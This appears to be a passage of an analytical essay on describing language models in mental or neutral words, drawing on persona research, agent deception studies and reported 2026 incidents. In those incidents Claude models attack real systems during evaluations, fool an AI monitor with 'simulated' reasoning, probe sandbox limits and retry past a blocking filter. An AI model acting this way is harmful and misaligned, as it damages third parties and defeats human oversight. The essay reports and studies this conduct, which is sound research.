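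*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a test in which the training examples of insecure code came with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models showed no broad misconduct when given no instruction or when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it.

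The comparison to a school play would not lead us to expect that last result, because an actor who has played a villain on request has no reason to become one when asked for careful work. The result makes more sense if training tied the misconduct to prompts that resemble the training prompts. An instruction about writing code resembles them in subject, whatever it asks for. This neutral account also predicts the main finding, that the misconduct mostly disappears without the instruction.

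The two accounts predict different results for an instruction that has no meaning. If the training prompts contained a random string of letters, the network could tie the misconduct to that string, so the neutral account predicts that leaving the string out of later prompts would also prevent the spread. On the persona selection model, a random string gives the Assistant no excuse for writing insecure code, so the misconduct should spread as before.

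Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to predict when a behaviour stays confined to the context in which a model learned it. They trained 120 models on four behaviours in 15 contexts, and compared the persona in each context with the model's default persona. The more similar the two were, the more narrowly the behaviour stayed in its context. For one Qwen model the correlation was 0.72, so similarity accounted for about half of the variation. The comparison with people thus suggested a successful measure, but the experiment was needed to show the direction of the effect. One could as easily have guessed that a change to something close to a person's usual character would show up everywhere.

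### Predicting the spread with a straight line

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, forecast how far bad behaviour spreads without considering what sort of character would behave that way. They measured a persona as the share of a model's answers that another language model classified as, for example, unsafe. They trained five models to give unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models also gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. They did the same for excessive flattery.

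To compare two such rates, they convert each into a position *z* on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. The positions then lie close to a straight line,

*z* (other subject) = *α* + *β* × *z* (training subject).

If *α* is −1 and *β* is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would also give them to about 16% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 42%. With a smaller *β*, the same rise in the medical rate would raise the home-repair rate by less.

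For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, one line accounted for at least 90% of the variation across all five models. The harder test is to fit the line to four models and use it to forecast the fifth. These forecasts explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo-3 was an exception for one pair of subjects, with a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

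Mukherjee and colleagues also found that unsafe behaviour spread less steeply when they adjusted only the last three layers of a network than when they adjusted only the first three, in 48 of 50 comparisons. Thinking about the Assistant as a person gives no reason to expect this, since people don't have layers that we can train separately.

A line like this can't fully replace the persona selection model, because someone has to measure the spread in several models before drawing the line. The line therefore could not have predicted the first discovery. Unlike the description "the model has become malicious," it gives a number once those measurements exist.

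Human descriptions also carry over poorly from one model to another, so knowing how one model plays a certain kind of person is a poor guide to how another will play the same kind. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as people with various attributes, 57 in all, and tested whether the effects on some answers could predict the effects on others. Within a single model, they often could. But for OLMo-3, predictions based on its own answers were significantly better than predictions based on the pattern in any of the six other models.

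### Mistakes that no person would make

Marks and colleagues discuss observations that seem to contradict their model in a section called "Complicating evidence". Models with advanced mathematical abilities have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, although no character would find such a string persuasive.

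They explain this by treating the network as a flawed author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know better. They compare the gibberish to getting the author drunk. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behaviour counts as evidence for the character and any other behaviour counts as a fault in the network that portrays it. The account of Dijkstra's stone as both more eager and lazier was hard to refute in the same way.

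Marks and colleagues say it would count against their view if the text served a purpose other than portraying the character, for example if an author used the numbers in a character's speech to send coded messages. Such a purpose would be hard to recognise from the text alone. Someone who predicts a model's behaviour from its character also has to know where the network is likely to fail, and knowing the character does not help with that.

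### The network or the character

Another objection is that this defence ascribes wants and beliefs to something other than the program. Marks and colleagues grant that it may be "fraught" to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network, and instead ascribe them to the Assistant, which they compare to a character in a story. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, this theory implies that the network has no values or motivations but can simulate personas that have them. Similarly, we can say that Hamlet wants revenge without implying anything about paper and ink. Dijkstra could accept all of this and still refuse to say that the program wants anything.

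The change of subject is reasonable if the aim is prediction, because users see the character's lines. But predictions about the character apply to the whole system only if nothing else in the network affects what the system does, and Marks and colleagues are unsure whether that is true. The views they describe range from one in which the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals, to one in which the network has alien goals of its own and uses the character as a mask.

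One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences also appear when the network writes the user's words. They gave the network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as effectively as possible. The message stopped just before the result, and the network continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the same network typically gave each result about half the probability across 50 variants. The experiment doesn't show whether the Assistant's traits leaked into everything the network writes or the network acquired preferences of its own.

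The distinction can also matter for detecting dishonesty. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to produce a character who knows the results and lies about them, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, so someone looking only for a lying character would miss that the system is still concealing information it could have given the user.

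Longer training with rewards could further weaken the persona selection model. Networks that learned chess and Go from random weights, with no human games to imitate, play to win without a human character behind their moves. Developers greatly expanded such training for language models in 2025. Marks and colleagues noticed no decline in the persona selection model's usefulness that year, but they expect it might decline later.

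### Forecasting the second half

Other researchers defend human words without any theory about characters. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have privately told colleagues that they want to avoid working with Bob, who has harassed people. One of the two has to work with him, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent can't be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the task without Bob all at once. Of 140 agents based on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee from working with Bob. Of those, 107 either made false claims or gave a true consideration as if it were their real reason.

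Taraz and colleagues say that such agents "deceive", and they respond to Summerfield and colleagues and to Gupta and colleagues, who criticize the use of human words. Citing Dennett, they argue that ascribing a goal to an agent after the first half of a run lets us forecast the second half "far better" than we could without it. They say this is "usually satisfied" in their experiments, but they report no score for such forecasts.

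In these results, a forecaster who always predicted that the agent would try to avoid Bob would be right in 135 of 140 cases, or 96%, without reading the first half of any run. Always predicting that the agent would give a false or misleading reason would be right for 79% of the agents that tried. A measurement of what ascribing a goal adds to these forecasts would therefore have to test whether it helps identify the exceptions or predict details, such as which excuse an agent will use.

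The word "deceive" could also mislead a forecaster, because we would expect a deceiver's private reasoning to mention the deception. Taraz and colleagues found that many agents noticed the evidence against their claims, then persuaded themselves that the claims were fair. They call this "motivated reasoning", another term from human psychology, and it predicts the traces better than "deception" does. A monitor looking for a stated intention to deceive would miss most of the cases.

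### A fair contest between descriptions

A fair test would compare forecasts made with the two kinds of description. Researchers could write two summaries of the first half of each run in a set, with the same facts and about the same length. In one, they might write that the agent wants to keep Alice away from Bob and is hiding the reason. In the other, they might write that the agent has claimed the second task in four messages, has not mentioned Bob, and has private messages in its input about avoiding him. Forecasters, randomly assigned to one kind of summary, would estimate the probabilities of particular events in the second half, such as the agent naming Bob or giving up the task.

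A common way to score such forecasts is the squared error,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an agent does name Bob, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49, so lower is better. A third group with no summary at all, and a simple rule such as "the agent will go on as before", would show whether either description adds anything.

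The test would also need questions about new training experiments, because the persona selection model is most promising for predicting their results. The researchers would have to choose the experiments before anyone knew how they would turn out. Otherwise they might pick the surprising successes and leave out cases in which the trained behavior didn't spread to other situations.

No published study seems to have scored human and neutral descriptions against each other. The survey by Evans's team came closest. The researchers surveyed judged results they had not yet seen, but they could think about them in whatever words they liked, so we can't tell from the survey which words help. Mukherjee and colleagues scored forecasts for models they had left out, but only the forecasts from their statistical line.

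Marks and colleagues have suggested at least one good test. A company that wants its assistant to keep its standing instructions secret could train it to say that it has none, or to say that it can't reveal them. Marks and colleagues predict that training the assistant to deny having instructions will make it more willing to lie about other things. Someone who expects behaviour to stay tied to prompts like those in training would predict little difference between the two methods.

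## Replacing the mental words, and who gets the blame

Anyone who wants people to stop saying that language models want and know things has to offer other words for the same facts. Halvar Flake, a security researcher, offered some in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL.

Flake pictures each token (a word or piece of a word) as a point in a space with many dimensions, so a text is a path through that space. A language model takes the latest stretch of the path, calculates a probability for every possible next point and picks one at random. If we fix the random picks in advance, the model is a mathematical function that turns one stretch of text into another. Flake finds it as odd to discuss the ethics, fear or survival instinct of such a function as to ask a meteorologist whether a numerical weather forecast might wake up.

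### Bounding the probability of bad text

For Flake, making a model safe means being able to calculate how often the function produces text that we don't want, and to keep that number below a limit. Part of the calculation is easy. The probability of one particular sequence *s* after a given prompt is

*P*(*s*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token of *s*. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the model gives that answer 9% of the time. To get the probability of any bad answer, we would add up *P*(*s*) for all the undesirable sequences. We could then say with certainty that the model produces one of them "once every N model evaluations".

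Nobody can calculate this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ were undesirable, the sum would have about 10⁷⁰ terms. Dijkstra's advice for such cases was to ignore the members of a set and work with its definition, but the set of undesirable sequences has no definition. Flake concedes that we can mostly describe "undesirable" only by example.

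Researchers have made some progress where they can define the set of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often one particular token is the model's most probable next token when the inputs are random tokens from a known distribution. These probabilities are between one in a billion and one in 100,000, too low to estimate by ordinary sampling with the computing time the researchers allowed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says such small probabilities matter because large-scale use can turn improbable events into eventual certainties. If a model gave a billion answers a day, an output with a chance of one in a billion per answer would occur on about 63% of days.

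*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar idea to harmful answers. It uses importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that produces harmful ones more often, and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in two in the second. We count each harmful draw as 0.000001 / 0.5, or two in a million. About half the draws are harmful, so the average is one in a million, and a hundred draws are enough to estimate it to within about 10%. The researchers found that many requests that usually get a safe answer eventually get a harmful one if someone keeps repeating them, even without any trick in the prompt.

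But the method needs a judge, a procedure that classifies answers as harmful or harmless, and whoever builds it still has to define "undesirable". If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the estimate for our one-in-a-million event will be about a thousand times too high, however well we sample.

Some repairs can also be described in neutral words, without saying what a model wants. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a training method in which someone has to supply scores for a model's outputs. A second model learns to find outputs with low scores, and training then makes those outputs less probable in the first model.

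Flake also points out that for any undesirable sequence, we can choose the context that makes it most probable, often just by asking the model to repeat it. A rate such as "once every N evaluations" can therefore be true only for a stated mixture of prompts. Worse, whether a sequence is undesirable may depend on facts outside the text. For example, the same commands could break into a computer set up for a training exercise, as the customer wanted, or into a stranger's computer, which is a crime.

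### Going to look at the pot

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan, of Imperial College London, asked for caution with mental words but did not call for a ban. He considers it harmless to say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, because nobody takes such remarks seriously enough to tell a mail server to try harder. The case is less clear for language models, because telling one to think step by step can improve its answers.

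Shanahan mainly advises distinguishing the bare model, which only gives probabilities for the next token, from the system around it. When a chatbot answers that Burundi is south of Rwanda, the bare model has made "Burundi" a probable continuation. Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. A word can be a probable continuation without completing a statement of fact, as "little" is after "Twinkle, twinkle".

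Shanahan (2024) explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that his advice was about when a word is appropriate. He rejected some readers' interpretation that language models can't have beliefs because they are just predictors. The word "belief" fits when someone finds something out and then acts differently, for example after going to see whether a pot is full of water. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but a system that can fetch web pages, run programs or steer a robot comes closer, so "belief" needs fewer caveats there. The agents of 2026 can look things up, so we can test them by showing them new evidence and seeing whether their actions change.

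### Five translations

Flake's approach is easier to judge with example sentences. The last translation below is adapted from one by the programmer Sean Goedecke, who replied to Flake.

| In mental words | In neutral words |
|---|---|
| The model wants to finish the task. | When something blocks one way of finishing the task, the model's next outputs usually begin another. |
| The model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. | The system's answers agree with this fact in many differently worded questions. |
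| The model decided to stop. | The model's outputs ended the activity in this run, and do so in a stated share of reruns from the same point. |
| The model lied. | The system stated something false, although it gives the true answer to the same question in other contexts. |
| GPT-4o is more obsequious than o3. | People would read GPT-4o's answers as obsequious more often than o3's. |

The neutral version of "wants" requires us to list the obstacles we tried, and it makes no prediction about others. "Wants" suggests that the model would also pass up a chance to quit, which can be wrong. One of the Claude models that entered real outside systems in 2026 had kept searching after its assigned target went offline. Anthropic reran the case with an added instruction that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In every rerun, the model gave up within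 four turns of discovering that the target was offline.

The translation of "knows" requires more than producing a probable next word. A system that can only complete one sentence about Rwanda may fail when someone asks which country is north of Burundi. But when we say a person knows a fact, we also expect them to use it for things we haven't asked about, such as planning a drive, and the translation leaves this out.

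"Decided" is the worst of the words compared. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the same model had realized its new target was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three involved. By September, Anthropic had replayed the run from the moment of that realization and reported that only 5.5% of the replays stopped within ten actions. None stopped when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. A person who took "It decided to stop" as a description of what the model is like would have guessed a much higher rate. The neutral version is longer but leaves out little.

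*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), which Shanahan co-wrote, distinguishes three cases in which a chatbot might be said to have "lied". The chatbot may make something up, play a character who says something false in good faith, or play a character who deceives. Asking the same question in different contexts can expose the third case, and the translation of "lied" includes this check. Researchers can also design a test so that they know what information the model had. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), one model negotiates with another using confidential facts from its prompt, and a third model scores the conversation for deception.

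A mental word can still be a useful warning. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 at various points whether it might be harming real systems, it acknowledged this in 13% of answers, and in 27% if the question said that the operators wouldn't see the reply. Saying "It lies to its operators" would alert them faster than the two percentages do. It would also overstate the finding, because Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

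In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke agrees with Flake that language models predict text, but argues that "obsequious" captures a real difference between two OpenAI models in one word. Goedecke compares avoiding the word to saying that the writers made a television character act in ways viewers would find unpleasant, instead of calling the character unpleasant. Goedecke thinks such words fit because developers train an assistant to write as a single personality would, an idea that the persona selection model develops.

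The neutral sentence about GPT-4o still contains "obsequious", but the word now reports readers' judgment instead of describing the model. This is an improvement because we can measure the difference by asking people. We could remove the word by counting how often each model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, but a model that never did this would get a perfect score even if it praised every poem it was shown.

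Goedecke also argues on moral grounds that we should err on the side of empathy, because people have often been wrong to deny that animals, or other people, have an inner life. That may be a reason to be polite to chatbots, but it doesn't make the word "obsequious" any more accurate.

### An error that nobody wrote

Dijkstra's proposal to say "error" instead of "bug" was a translation of this kind. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, he argued that the change puts the blame on the programmer, and that a program people would call "almost correct" because it has only one bug becomes simply "wrong".

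Both benefits depend on having a specification for the output and a programmer who wrote the faulty line, and a language model has neither. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. In seven runs, they attacked the systems of real organizations instead, and calling this an error implies that somebody made it.

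Several people made ordinary errors. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests misunderstood each other, and neither noticed that the test machines had internet access, although the instructions said they didn't. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

Anthropic had designed training exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these exercises and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse in safety tests, so the company chose it. Anthropic now believes that this choice was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. In a later comparison of how far models explain away inconvenient evidence, scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the chosen version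 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8.

So people can make an error by choosing the wrong training material, even though nobody wrote the resulting behaviour. This kind of error is vaguer than the kind Dijkstra had in mind. He could point to a faulty instruction and prove that the corrected program was right. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it can show that a different choice improves an average score.

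Flake compares mental words for language models to blaming earthquakes on the wrath of the gods, which is close to Dijkstra's complaint about "bug". In its first account, in July, Anthropic used mental words to excuse its models, although Flake's comparison might lead us to expect a company to use them to shift the blame onto its model. It wrote that the models had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, Anthropic withdrew this judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

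### Three descriptions and their repairs

If the incidents were an operator's error, the remedy is to fix the tests. In July, Anthropic listed measures that could have helped, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs as the tests run, and telling the models which systems they may attack. It was following the practice of the "blameless postmortem", in which engineers look for faults in their procedures rather than for culprits. These are probably the easiest and most reliable fixes for these particular tests, since nothing would have happened on a closed network. But we still wouldn't know what the models will do the next time somebody leaves a connection open.

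If we describe an incident as a function's output, it is a harmful text that the model produces at a certain rate after a certain input. We can then change the input or filter the output, and Anthropic tried both. It inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone into replays of Mythos 5's run. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Someone who thinks of the reminder as an order would not expect this drop, because a person would remember an order for more than three turns.

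The result for filters supports Flake even more clearly. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. In its reasoning before acting, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When researchers deleted the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Deleting the reasoning doesn't always help, though. The monitor caught the newest of the three models only because that model had written about the harm it was doing.

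The third description is that the models acted recklessly, the word Anthropic chose in September. Anthropic defined recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. This suggests training the model to give up when it should, as in the exercises with impossible tasks, and looking for the same tendency in other kinds of work, since reckless people are seldom reckless in only one. Anthropic set up simulated software and data engineering tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the limits of its test environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. A description that mentioned only the outputs in hacking exercises would have given no reason to run this test.

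Human words can also lead people to the wrong fix. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic added such evidence to replays that began just before the model settled on its plan. The model then remarked that the systems might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as it had without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay.

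In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real company but that it had permission to attack it. Anthropic's researchers therefore correctly expected that more evidence that the target was real would make no real difference. The model acted against the target in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of those with the extra evidence. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. By Shanahan's standard, "it believes that it has permission" is a fairly good description of Opus 4.7, because its actions changed with the evidence about permission, while "it believes that this is a simulation" is a poor description of Mythos 5. Both models had stated their supposed beliefs, so researchers could tell the difference only by changing the evidence and measuring how the models' actions changed.

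### Insiders and dice

In 2025, Flake singled out the claim that an AI agent could become an insider threat and therefore needs monitoring. Flake called this unsurprising, because anything can happen once somebody connects a random sequence generator to a computer's command line, but also baffling, because people were talking as if their dice might decide to conspire against them.

Microsoft has since used such language in its advice to companies. *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some AI agents may become double agents, and also recommended treating AI as a teammate. Microsoft's chief executive went further in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), advising companies to treat all the most advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes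 or fall under an attacker's control. Nadella observed that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a specific piece of code, which they can't do with these models. He therefore recommended that companies limit what a model can access, record what it does, and make sure that an authorized person can always stop it mid-task.

Flake's best reply is that this is good advice and doesn't need the comparison with insiders. The main measure is to keep the controls outside the model. Nadella bases it on a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Engineers can apply that principle to a random sequence generator without supposing it has motives.

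Much of what companies do about human insiders, such as checking references and relying on the fear of dismissal or prison, would make no sense for a model. Companies also have employees check each other's work, which helps because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time, but two copies of one model easily might. Nadella accounts for this by asking that no model verify its own work. Comparing models to employees would not have suggested applying that rule to copies.

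The comparison with dice is misleading in a different way, because dice don't respond to a barrier. In a limited number of reruns, Anthropic had a filter block Mythos 5's harmful actions. The model often tried to get around the block with similar actions, which the filter also blocked. Anthropic expects that the filter would usually stop the model, but did not test enough to know how often it would fail. Flake could explain the repeated attempts without mental words, since the block becomes part of the text from which the function calculates its next output. But an engineer who thought of dice might underestimate the danger. If a filter misses 5% of harmful actions, its mistakes are independent, and the model responds to each block with another variation, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 64%.

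Flake's vocabulary works best for the barrier itself. A program that keeps all messages inside a network can be short, is written by a person, and has an exact specification. Dijkstra's method suits it because a proof that it works covers all the texts the model could produce, at least 10⁴⁷⁰ of them, without anyone asking what the model wants. Such a barrier, correctly installed, would have prevented the 2026 incidents. But companies also want agents that send email and change customers' records. Some messages that such an agent is allowed to send will be harmful, and no rule about permissions can pick them out. To handle those, the company again needs either a definition of "undesirable" or a good description of what the model tends to do.
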